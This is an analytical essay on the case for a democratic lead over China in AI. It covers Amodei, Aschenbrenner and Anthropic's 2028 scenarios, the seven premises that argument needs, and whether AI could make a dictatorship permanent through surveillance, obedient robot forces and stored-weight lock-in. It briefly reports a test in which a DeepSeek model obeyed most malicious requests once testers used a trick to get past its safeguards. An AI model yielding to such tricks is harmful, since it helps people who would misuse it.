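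The other three defences are limits on power. Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and urged great caution with fully autonomous weapons. Democracies should then try to establish an international taboo against the worst abuses, some of which he thought should count as crimes against humanity. Finally, the public should watch AI companies closely, and the companies could promise, for example, not to build private stocks of military equipment or use their products to manipulate opinion.

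He also argued that a lead would help with safety, because autocracies without chips would reach powerful AI a few years later, and democracies could spend some of that time building it more carefully, under common rules for all their companies. He thought export controls could gain a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips. He admitted that taking time for safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead, and he returned to the problem in his autumn 2026 essays on pacing AI development.

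### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made the argument in a policy paper in May 2026. The paper treats *compute*, the supply of advanced chips that train and run AI models, as the main constraint on China. It cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading chip company, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones anyway by smuggling chips, using American chips in foreign datacentres, which export law does not cover, and *distillation*. In distillation, a laboratory uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers, then trains its own model on them.

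In the company's favourable scenario for 2028, America has closed these routes, and its lead of 12 to 24 months is growing. Chinese companies can sell AI only to a narrow group of autocracies, while the rest of the world economy runs on American systems. This makes America a more attractive ally, so the coalition grows and has more influence over global rules. The larger market also strengthens American companies. The lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI, trade and other matters.

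In the unfavourable scenario, America has left the routes open or loosened its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them in its economy and armed forces faster than America adopts its own. Its military hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure. Datacentres built by Huawei and Alibaba spread cheap, good-enough AI through poorer countries, which gives the CCP influence there. Anthropic's introduction to the paper says China could overtake America, though it does not do so in the scenario. The company counts near-parity as a defeat, so it is asking for much more than a narrow lead.

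The paper recommends that the American government close the loopholes for smuggled chips, foreign datacentres and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement. It also recommends punishing distillation, perhaps by making it clearly illegal, and helping laboratories share information about it. Its third recommendation is to promote exports of American AI.

These scenarios make American policy look like the main factor in the outcome, and they leave out some important cases. China might build enough good chips of its own despite tighter controls. America might get its two-year lead and then lose control of a system it had built, or its government might use the lead against its own citizens. Amodei had written about the last two dangers only four months earlier.

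In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* restated the entente as a global coalition. He compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, and defend one another with AI. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit less like-minded countries that met its standards. In 2024 he had wanted countries to support promoting democracy in return for AI's benefits. The newer condition would be easier for an undemocratic government to accept, because its ruler could stay in office. It also deals more directly with lock-in, because he would have to give up the tools that might make his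 rule permanent.

### Where they differ

Aschenbrenner is most afraid that a rival will defeat America outright. Amodei worries at least as much about repression, which he wants to prevent even if no country could conquer the others. Altman and many of the politicians talk more about influence and rules, as does Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the country leading in AI would shape the world order, and that it mattered whether AI with democratic or authoritarian values set the standard.

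The worry about who sets the rules is the easiest to believe, because countries already compete over them. Chhabra cites 5G mobile networks, where he says subsidised Chinese equipment crowded out competitors. But this worry is also the weakest reason for extreme measures. A country that loses a contest over standards can try again with the next technology, whereas the case for racing to superintelligence depends on the loss being permanent. Politicians often speak as if the choice were between freedom and tyranny while describing something closer to the 5G contest.

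Proponents also want the same lead to deter or overpower adversaries, give democracies something to bargain with, and buy time for safety. These uses compete, because a country that spends a year of its lead on making AI safe loses that year of military advantage. To ease this conflict, Amodei would lengthen the lead through export controls and spend only part of it. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when America is far ahead. Aschenbrenner would not bargain seriously until America was sure to win.

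They differ most on how far to trust a democratic government with such power. Aschenbrenner thinks anyone with superintelligence would be terribly tempted to use it to crush opposition. He hopes the American constitution and free societies' habit of correcting errors will be enough to prevent this, and he proposes no new legal limits in his chapter on China. None of Anthropic's three requests would limit democratic governments either. Amodei himself proposed specific limits in his June 2026 essay. He called for courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, and for a ban on using them inside the United States. He also wanted to stop the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance, and to give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

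One objection is that such limits come too late if a few companies and a government already hold all the power. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a reply to Amodei by an OpenAI researcher, argues that America has lasted because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. The essay likens using centralised power to reach a decentralised future to a bloody revolution, which often ends in an authoritarian regime. Amodei proposes putting the safeguards in place while democracies are building the lead. That depends on governments accepting limits on a weapon while they are racing to get it.

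### What evidence do they cite?

Most of the evidence in these statements concerns what the CCP has already done. Altman instead cited intentions, namely Russian president Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would rule the world and China's plan to lead the field by 2030. The other main statements cite the evidence below. Xinjiang is the region of western China where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, live.

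| Statement | Repression in China | Conduct abroad and military use |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Tens of millions of deaths under Mao; a million Uyghurs in camps; the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms; phone tracking, DNA databases, facial recognition and citizen informers | Police pressure on the families of people who protest overseas; the aim of taking Taiwan; the pursuit of a China-centred world order |
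| House Select Committee on the CCP | Huawei AI that can trigger a "Uyghur alarm" | A robot dog armed with a machine gun; DeepSeek sending American users' data to the CCP; smuggled chips |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI surveillance, including of Uyghurs | Exports of surveillance technology; suspected propaganda through TikTok |
| Anthropic | Censorship; facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang | Surveillance exports to other autocracies; hacking of companies and governments; army purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles |

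Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese developers take less care over safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a CAISI test, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This evidence supports a different reason for wanting a lead, because a careless laboratory is dangerous under any form of government.

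### Do the authors gain from their conclusion?

Most of the leading proponents would profit if governments did what they ask. Altman and Amodei run companies that compete with Chinese ones, and Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment firm that bets on AI. Anthropic's three requests would deprive its Chinese rivals of chips, protect its models from copying and help it sell abroad. Altman asked for more datacentres and power plants, which OpenAI needs. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also reads his op-ed as suggesting that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

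Critics say these companies have no right to speak for democracy. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their products, even as they predicted that AI would take people's jobs and might destroy the world. A writer in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of perfecting the power he warns about and handing it to the American military, and calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". When Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the host told him a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's talk of its mission as marketing.

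Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to make these arguments. He replies partly by asking for restraints on companies like his own. He lists AI companies among the actors to fear, and in June 2026 he called for mandatory outside testing of the most advanced models and for government power to block their release. He also says that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. According to Chhabra, Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve any company, anywhere in the world, whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions.

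These costs are real, though it is hard to say how large. Amodei notes that Anthropic publicly disagreed with government policy for a year while its value rose more than sixfold, which suggests that speaking out did not hurt it much. But people with similar interests disagree about what to do. Nvidia would earn more if it could sell China its best chips. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg has argued for giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" so that a few companies and governments cannot control the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Politicians of both parties, who don't run AI companies, have also accepted the argument for a democratic lead.

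The authors' interests matter most when readers have to take their word for a claim. Outsiders can check the evidence about Xinjiang or Huawei's chip output more easily than they can check Amodei's belief that powerful AI is very likely only a few years away, which he bases partly on what he has seen inside Anthropic. The urgency of his case depends on that forecast.

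## What has to be true for the argument to work?

No proponent sets the argument out step by step, but in its full form it needs seven premises:

1. Powerful AI will arrive soon enough for today's policy to decide who leads in it.
2. Such AI can remove the usual causes of a dictatorship's fall.
3. An autocracy that led in AI could impose its terms on other countries.
4. China's government would do so if it could.
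5. A democratic winner would leave the future open to revision.
6. Democracies can win a lead and keep it by acceptable means.
7. Seeking a lead does not add more danger than it removes, and no better option exists.

Premises 2 to 4 describe a danger. The others are about whether a democratic lead, sought now, is a good remedy for it.

### Where the premises come from

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic all openly state the premise about timing. Anthropic expects people to look back on 2026 as the year when America could have pulled well ahead in AI.

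Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic differ in how confidently they describe the danger. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could remove "basically all historical threats" to a dictator, and that a lead of only months might be militarily decisive. Amodei says that people without powerful AI would find it very difficult to overthrow a government that had it. Anthropic says only that AI may free rulers from dependence on human enforcers and could alter the balance of power.

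None of them argues at length that China would impose its terms on the world. Aschenbrenner relies on the Chinese Communist Party's record. Amodei ranks China first among the threats because of its AI industry, form of government and surveillance state, which is a judgement about what China could do. Anthropic points out that the party wants to lead in AI and that Chinese military strategists hope to surpass the American armed forces, but many governments would like to have the strongest military without planning to rule the world.

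The argument depends on a democratic winner leaving the future open. Aschenbrenner mostly hopes for this in his chapter, and Anthropic assumes it in its favourable scenario. Amodei thinks democracies must make it true by accepting limits on their own use of AI.

Anthropic does the most to defend the claim that democracies can keep a lead, but nobody says which means would be unacceptable. Kannegieter (2024) warned in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of Aschenbrenner, that governments that thought they had three years left might nationalise laboratories, shut out foreign researchers or ban some large models. He thought such steps could stifle the collaboration that would make AI safe.

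Aschenbrenner and Amodei both say no better option exists, and they dismiss the alternatives quickly. Amodei argues that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Others have since proposed ways around this. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

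### Do proponents show the links or assert them?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls Amodei's case against a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots or is better at getting AI into its factories and hospitals. A lead would matter if, for instance, China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair, but a higher place on a general ranking of models would not show that it could do this. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained crews, which a better model alone does not supply.

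The proponents' best answer is that powerful AI would improve all these things at once. Amodei imagines a country with 100 million artificial geniuses assigning 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to weapons research and so on. If AI can do this, a general lead in AI would soon become a lead in each area Bauschard lists. Bauschard has a good reply, which is to ask why anyone should assume that the American government will still control AI strong enough to make factories, energy and alliances unimportant.

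The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's beliefs about China to religious faith. The comparison is unfair for Anthropic's claims about chips, because the company supports them with a federal case over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China and a quote from a Chinese executive who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". It fits the claims about conquest much better, because they concern weapons that nobody has built.

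Amodei would probably accept some of this. He writes that nothing in *The Adolescence of Technology* is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", and that people have to plan anyway. He asks the reader to imagine a national security adviser in 2027 when a country of 50 million people appears, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The adviser could not prove that the country was hostile, but would be foolish to ignore it.

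### A domestic version and a global version

In the domestic version of the argument, the victims are China's own people. This version does not need premise 3, since a ruler can oppress his subjects without being able to conquer anyone. It also needs much less from premise 4, because the party already uses AI for repression at home. The global version, in which everyone is at risk, needs all seven premises.

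An American lead does not by itself free anyone in China. Someone who cares mainly about the domestic version should want democracies to keep chips and surveillance equipment from police states, help dissidents get around censorship, and make any bargain with those states depend on their giving up AI repression. That person should reject Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference and worry less about having a better model than China's.

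The global version supports tighter security at AI laboratories, military AI, and better protection for nuclear forces. Amodei recommends the last of these, although he doubts that it would be enough. Under the global version, non-interference may be a reasonable concession for peace. A treaty that reliably kept both the United States and China from building superintelligence would also remove much of the global danger, but it would do little for a Chinese dissident. Export controls are one of the few policies that both versions support, but they only postpone the domestic danger.

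Proponents often use evidence for one version to support the other. For example, the surveillance of Uyghurs is strong evidence of how the party treats people it already rules, but much weaker evidence that it would try to rule Americans.

### How likely is the whole chain?

If each of the seven premises is 80 percent likely, and they are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the others, the chance that all seven are true is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 percent. At 90 percent each, the chance is 48 percent, and at 60 percent each, it is less than 3 percent. A reader can therefore think each premise is likely and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

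The premises are not independent. If recursive self-improvement works, powerful AI will come sooner and a small lead may grow into a large one. Anyone who accepts premise 1 for this reason should also be more confident in premise 3. If all seven premises were true or false together, the chance that all were true would be 80 percent.

Other connections make the conclusion less likely. AI that could overpower nuclear states would tempt a democratic government too, which counts against premise 5. Rapid self-improvement would leave less time to make AI safe, which counts against premise 7. If each of the seven premises is 80 percent likely, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent, depending on how much they support or conflict with each other. Multiplying the estimates is therefore a poor guide to the combined probability.

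A low total probability would not be enough to dismiss the argument either. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and a permanent world dictatorship would be far worse than a fire. Amodei reasons this way when he accepts that nuclear deterrence might still protect democracies from a country with powerful AI, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. Evidence that deterrence would probably survive would weaken a claim that conquest was likely, but it would not fully answer him. He makes a stronger claim about the danger within China, where he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome.

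High stakes can make up for doubts about whether the danger is real, but not for doubts about whether the remedy works. If racing cut the risk of permanent dictatorship from 4 to 2 percent but raised the risk of losing control of AI from 3 to 6 percent, the combined risk would rise from 7 to 8 percent. In that case, the worse these outcomes are, the stronger the reason not to race.

Kannegieter warns that leaders who believe they are in a fight for survival can justify almost anything, and cites how fear that communism would spread helped take the United States into the Vietnam War. Amodei shares some of this worry. He rejects the idea that any action is justified when humanity is at stake, and wants stronger evidence of imminent danger before governments go much further. He thinks chip controls meet his standard because they are simple and seem mostly to work, but four months after he wrote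 this, his company, Anthropic, described large gaps in them.

### Is powerful AI close enough?

Premise 1 fails if powerful AI arrives so late that China has enough advanced chips of its own, because today's export controls will then not decide who leads. It also fails if powerful AI arrives before governments have time to act. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips in foreign datacentres, but the Senate had still not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper in May.

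In 2024 the main objection was that powerful AI was much further away than Aschenbrenner thought. Kannegieter cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do jobs like their own by 2060. He argued that language models could not reason, and noted that the best one scored 43 percent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 84 percent for humans. He also doubted that developers would soon stop models from making things up.

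Progress in AI has since weakened much of this objection. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on a newer ARC test, according to ARC Prize, which runs it. Kannegieter's worry about invented answers has held up better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November that when GPT-6.2 Astra did not get a factual question right, it guessed 59 percent of the time instead of saying it did not know.

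The most useful measurements for premise 1 come from METR, a research group that rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Amodei put it at about four hours in January 2026, and METR reported in November that it had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, AI would complete tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, by late 2028. These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check, so success does not prove that AI could run a weapons programme. But they are close to the work of AI research, on which recursive self-improvement depends.

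Amodei thinks self-improvement has begun. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This made him more cautious, and he called for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So the evidence for premise 1 has also made its best-known supporter more worried about the speed of development, which bears on premise 7.

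How much democracies can slow down depends on the size of their lead. In the Stanford FSI interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated the lead at six to nine months and thought it might be about 18 months without distillation. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried because America has a roughly ninefold advantage in AI computing power, which he expects to matter more as AI does more of the research.

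Even if AI progress is slow, Amodei would refuse to sell China chips. He argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever America does, so sales would only help it in the meantime. That is a reasonable trade policy, but if progress is slow, it no longer supports the claim that today's decisions will settle who rules the future. Amodei thinks controls can hold China back for a few years at most. Kannegieter points out that an extra decade would give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to build some trust. A deliberate delay until 2040 would have similar effects, but it would also give China 14 years to make better chips unless China agreed to limits too. Salib thinks China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

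The argument also changes if the competition has no finish line, meaning no point at which one side wins for good. Anthropic rejects the word "race" for this reason, yet it describes a once-in-a-generation chance to secure the lead. Without a finish line, a democracy that falls behind can catch up, but one that gets ahead must keep winning indefinitely. The urgency makes sense only if a lead can become permanent. Anthropic suggests it might, because more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods and then better AI, which speeds up the next round. A lead would become permanent if this process kept accelerating, but not if it slowed down or followers could copy the results.

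A temporary lead would still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and combine software flaws on its own. With the model's help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. But a lead of a few months would make a dictatorship permanent only if the leading country could use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

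## Could AI make a dictatorship permanent at home?

Dictators lose power to their own colleagues far more often than to crowds in the street. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, studied the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means outside their countries' constitutions. He could establish what happened to 303 of them:

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
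|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Someone assassinated him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. He leaves out leaders who died naturally, lost an election or passed power to an heir. His figures therefore do not measure how often succession weakens a regime, the factor Caplan thought had mattered most in the Soviet Union and China.

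Dictatorships often survive the fall of their dictators. When Islamic extremists killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, his colleague Hosni Mubarak replaced him and the same ruling group stayed in power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, studied 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. They counted a regime as over only when the basic rules about who could lead changed. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

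The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was only 8 years for military regimes and for *personalist* ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments. According to *Paths to Power*, Majalla's review of the same authors' later book, about a third of autocracies end with a coup and about a quarter with an election. Autocracies with a dominant party, such as China, last twice as long as the others.

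Popular revolt has become a bigger danger to dictators since the Cold War. *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014) extended Svolik's data to 2012. Coups ended the rule of about half of all autocrats in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10 percent in the last decade of the data. The share who fell to revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War, and reached one in four between 2010 and 2012, the years of the Arab uprisings.

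Ordinary dictatorships are far from permanent. Suppose a regime faces the same risk of collapse every year and has an even chance of lasting 14 years. If AI removed 90 percent of that risk, the regime would have an even chance of lasting 140 years. Removing 99 percent would extend that to 1,400 years. Real risks vary from year to year, but a ruler who wants to stay in power forever has to prevent the rare causes of collapse as well as the common ones.

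### Coups and mutinies

Svolik argues that coups are common because a dictator needs allies, such as generals and party officials, and no court can make him keep his promises to them. Their only protection is the threat to remove him. A few people can carry out a coup, but only if most of the country's soldiers and police stand aside. In 1969 Muammar Qaddafi seized Libya with a few allies and 48 rounds of ammunition.

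Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes robot forces that would obey their orders. Against a dictator who had them, disloyal officers would have no troops to bring over to their side, and nobody in the ranks could refuse to fire on a crowd. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu might well have survived the uprising of 1989 with such forces. When a rally in Bucharest turned against him, he ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest.

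Fully autonomous weapons are one of the four tools of autocracy that Amodei fears most. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. This scenario is mostly extrapolation. Drones have been key to Ukraine's defence against Russia, but Amodei acknowledges that they are not yet fully autonomous and are only a tiny fraction of what powerful AI might make possible. Policing a city also differs from destroying a tank because police have to search buildings, make arrests and guard prisoners, and no state has handed this work to machines.

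A ruler who wanted such a force would have to stay in power while building it. While he depends on his allies, their threat to remove him limits what he can do. Once the robots obey him alone, that threat disappears and he becomes what Svolik calls an "established" autocrat, as Stalin did after his purges. His allies can foresee this, so they have most reason to act while he is still installing the system. Svolik thinks rulers seldom become established, but some do, because allies who are unsure that a rebellion would succeed may let a ruler gain power step by step.

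A ruling party could protect itself from mutiny and revolt by making its AI systems obey a majority of its top committee, but the committee could still remove its leader or choose a reformer like Gorbachev. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that personal rule makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led ones fall sooner. A Chinese leader who used AI to escape his party's control might therefore weaken the regime, unless AI also solved the problem of succession.

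Established autocrats still lose power, but for other reasons. In Svolik's examples, Qaddafi fell to an uprising, Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein. Robotic police might have saved Qaddafi, and an AI successor might have continued Stalin's rule. To save Saddam, AI would have had to make Iraq a match for the United States.

### Plots, protests and opinions

People who want to overthrow a government have to find one another first. Amodei expects powerful AI could break into any computer system, and read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never openly said so, and detect disloyal groups as they formed. This would also make the drones more useful, because the state could use them to follow a few thousand people instead of a billion.

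In 2014 Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expected social media to make revolts more common by publicising abuses and making it easier to gather a crowd. But police can also identify protesters by reading the messages used to organise them. Until recently states could collect far more than they could read. Amodei writes that the US government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without breaking the constitution. Nobody could have sorted through the recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and estimate the loyalties of most citizens.

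Today's technology is much closer to reading everything than to judging loyalty accurately. Suppose that in a country of a billion adults, one person in 10,000 is plotting against the government, and an AI system judges 99 percent of people correctly. It will catch 99,000 of the 100,000 plotters but also accuse about ten million innocent people, so only about one suspect in a hundred will be guilty. For even half of its suspects to be guilty, it could wrongly accuse no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. Aschenbrenner assumes nearly perfect lie detection.

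A ruthless government could tolerate many mistakes, especially if machines let it cheaply watch ten million suspects closely instead of arresting them. But mass arrests on such poor evidence would weaken people's reason to obey, because loyalty offers little protection when loyal people are almost as likely to go to prison as disloyal ones.

Personalised propaganda, another tool Amodei describes, would change what people want, so that fewer of them needed watching. He imagines an AI agent that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape all of their opinions. He thinks much stronger versions of today's models could brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology. As evidence, he cites people who have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots and others who have formed romantic attachments to them. These cases show that AI can have a powerful hold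 on some users, but not that a government could instil a chosen belief in a whole population, including people who distrust the government and know who supplies the software.

### Bad decisions and succession

The last of Amodei's tools is strategic advice. He calls it a "virtual Bismarck", after the chancellor who unified Germany, and says it could make the other three tools work better. Dictators make mistakes that good advice might prevent. Ceauşescu's government called the rally that turned against him. About a quarter of autocracies end with an election, and some of those rulers presumably expected to win. Majalla lists the Soviet elite's misperceptions about what reform would do as one cause of the Soviet collapse.

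AI could also replace some of the institutions that dictators use to learn about their own regimes. A ruler can learn from fraudulent local elections which officials can bring out voters, and weak legislatures help him divide the spoils among his supporters. A ruler who got this information from surveillance could abolish both, but he would then have one less independent way to notice when his AI was wrong.

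Advice helps less with succession, because a ruler can't control what his successors will want. A government could try to avoid the problem by copying its ruler. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to closely imitate his personality. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of him. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely unless outsiders interfered.

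This would prevent the softening under new leaders that Caplan described, but it would require much more advanced technology than an obedient police force would. Uploading a mind is far beyond present science, and an AI that imitated a ruler's manner might still choose differently from him in a situation he had never faced. He would have to trust the imitation with everything, and he could not correct it after his death. Biological life extension, another possibility MacAskill raises, would avoid this problem but leave the ruler vulnerable to assassination and accidents.

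### Can a regime's goals last for ever?

The claim that AI could preserve a regime for millions of years was at first quite speculative. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, the blog Cold Takes listed lock-in among the weakest points of its argument that this could be the most important century in history. It called its treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and pointed readers to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. In 2022 Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman published the technical case in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

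Engineers could train an AI to understand a constitution or a set of values in as much detail as they liked, and then save its *weights*, the long list of numbers that determines how it behaves, as a digital file. People pass on their values imperfectly, through children, books and courts, but a computer can copy that file exactly.

Stored files decay, so engineers keep several copies to correct the errors. Suppose that between yearly checks one bit in a million goes wrong in each copy. With three copies, a program can compare them and keep the value that at least two share. The result is wrong only if two copies fail in the same place, which happens to about three bits in a trillion. With seven copies, four would have to fail in the same place, and an AI ten trillion bits long would pick up about one wrong bit every three billion years.

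This calculation assumes that copies fail independently. A fire, an earthquake or a war might destroy several at once, so the regime would need to keep them far apart. It would also need to spread out the power stations, chips and factories required to run them again. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a civilisation with advanced AI could do this, and could survive any likely natural disaster.

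A working AI is harder to preserve than a stored one because its goals may change as it learns from experience. One proposed remedy is to start up the stored original and have it check the working systems. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to a US Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution meant. The regime would also make its police and soldiers obey the AI that guarded its constitution, and forbid anyone to build machines that did not obey it.

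The storage and copying are ordinary engineering, but nobody has shown that an AI can be trained to have exactly the goals its makers intended. Error correction would preserve any mistake in the original. The checking is also vulnerable, because the original would know nothing about events after its training until somebody briefed it, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its verdict.

The regime does not need all of this on the first day. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, the government needs seven steps to last a thousand years and has about a 48 percent chance of completing them. Lasting a million years takes only 17 steps, with about a 17 percent chance of success. If the risk of failure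 started at 10 percent and halved at each step, the government's chance of lasting for ever would be about 81 percent.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions, that each success doubles the period of security and that the risk does not grow. Past dictators also tried to use their time in power to become more secure, by jailing rivals and promoting friends, yet the median regime lasted only 14 years. MacAskill expects a different outcome because AI would remove the main sources of surprise. Rulers would no longer die, rebellions would fail, forecasts would improve, and eventually there would be few inventions left to upset the order.

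He also thinks a permanent dictatorship might not look like Orwell's. Most of the minds in such a society would probably be artificial, and their makers could choose their preferences. With enough technology, the regime might choose the preferences of human children as well. A regime that knew its citizens would never want to rebel would not need to watch them, so it could be permanent without being totalitarian. Proponents of a democratic lead usually describe police drones and informers, but a contented population would be much harder for outsiders to help.

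### What its own theorists concede

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an AI-run institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Their longest estimates depend on these conditions, which describe a world order. A single country would still have neighbours that might attack it, outgrow it or unsettle its leaders.

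In his Forethought essay, MacAskill accepts that one country could use AI to lock in its institutions. He thinks this could last indefinitely if the country eventually dominated the world or could keep a stable share of global power. Keeping a stable share depends partly on whether defence is much easier than attack. If it were, a repressive state could hold off attackers for a very long time. In the past, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways around them.

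A ruler could also end the arrangement himself, by giving up power or changing his mind after long reflection. MacAskill doesn't think this is likely, because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument, and because people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. He is not confident that the events he describes will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to influence.

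He also thinks it matters much more whether a set of values survives than whether a particular ruler or government does. The CCP might keep power for centuries while its beliefs changed beyond recognition, as they changed a good deal between Mao and Deng. It would matter a great deal to people living under the party whether its rule or its beliefs had become permanent.

### Would the ruler know what his subjects think?

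The *dictator's dilemma* is that people who fear a ruler hide the truth from him, so he knows less the more he represses them. Powerful AI seems to solve this problem, because a ruler who can read private messages doesn't have to rely on what people dare to tell him.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that AI could make the problem worse. An AI system learns from data, and an autocratic government shapes that data by censoring some opinions and frightening people out of expressing others. The system may then repeat the ruler's beliefs back to him with the apparent authority of a machine. He becomes more confident and more wrong, which could make him more dangerous to other countries.

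The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using censorship data from China. He found that AI censored less accurately when there had been more censorship and repression before, because people's caution had removed useful information from its training data. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to reveal their real views. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from the free world helped because people there say openly what people under a dictatorship conceal.

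Yang's experiment is some of the best direct evidence for the dilemma, but it concerns a fairly narrow task. Today's large language models are trained on text that comes largely from countries with a free press, so they may already be able to recognise dissent. Surveillance also collects information that is harder to fake than a public post, such as where people go, what they buy and whom they meet. But an estimate of someone's secret opinion is hard to check, and a system trained on the judgements of the security services will also learn their prejudices.

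Yang's result also suggests that the free neighbours Caplan thought weakened a dictatorship may also strengthen it, by supplying the honest speech from which its AI learns. A world dictatorship would have no such supply once the old data went out of date, so it might know less and less about its subjects.

Ignorance would not necessarily bring down an AI dictatorship. Caplan's history of Stalin and Mao suggests that a ruler can be disastrously wrong about his people's lives and still keep power. Soviet leaders got into trouble when they tried to change the system without understanding it. A dictator who never attempted reform and whose police never refused an order could probably keep power while knowing much less than Gorbachev needed to. The dilemma is a stronger reason to expect an AI dictatorship to govern badly than to expect it to fall.

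### Could the ruler trust the machine?

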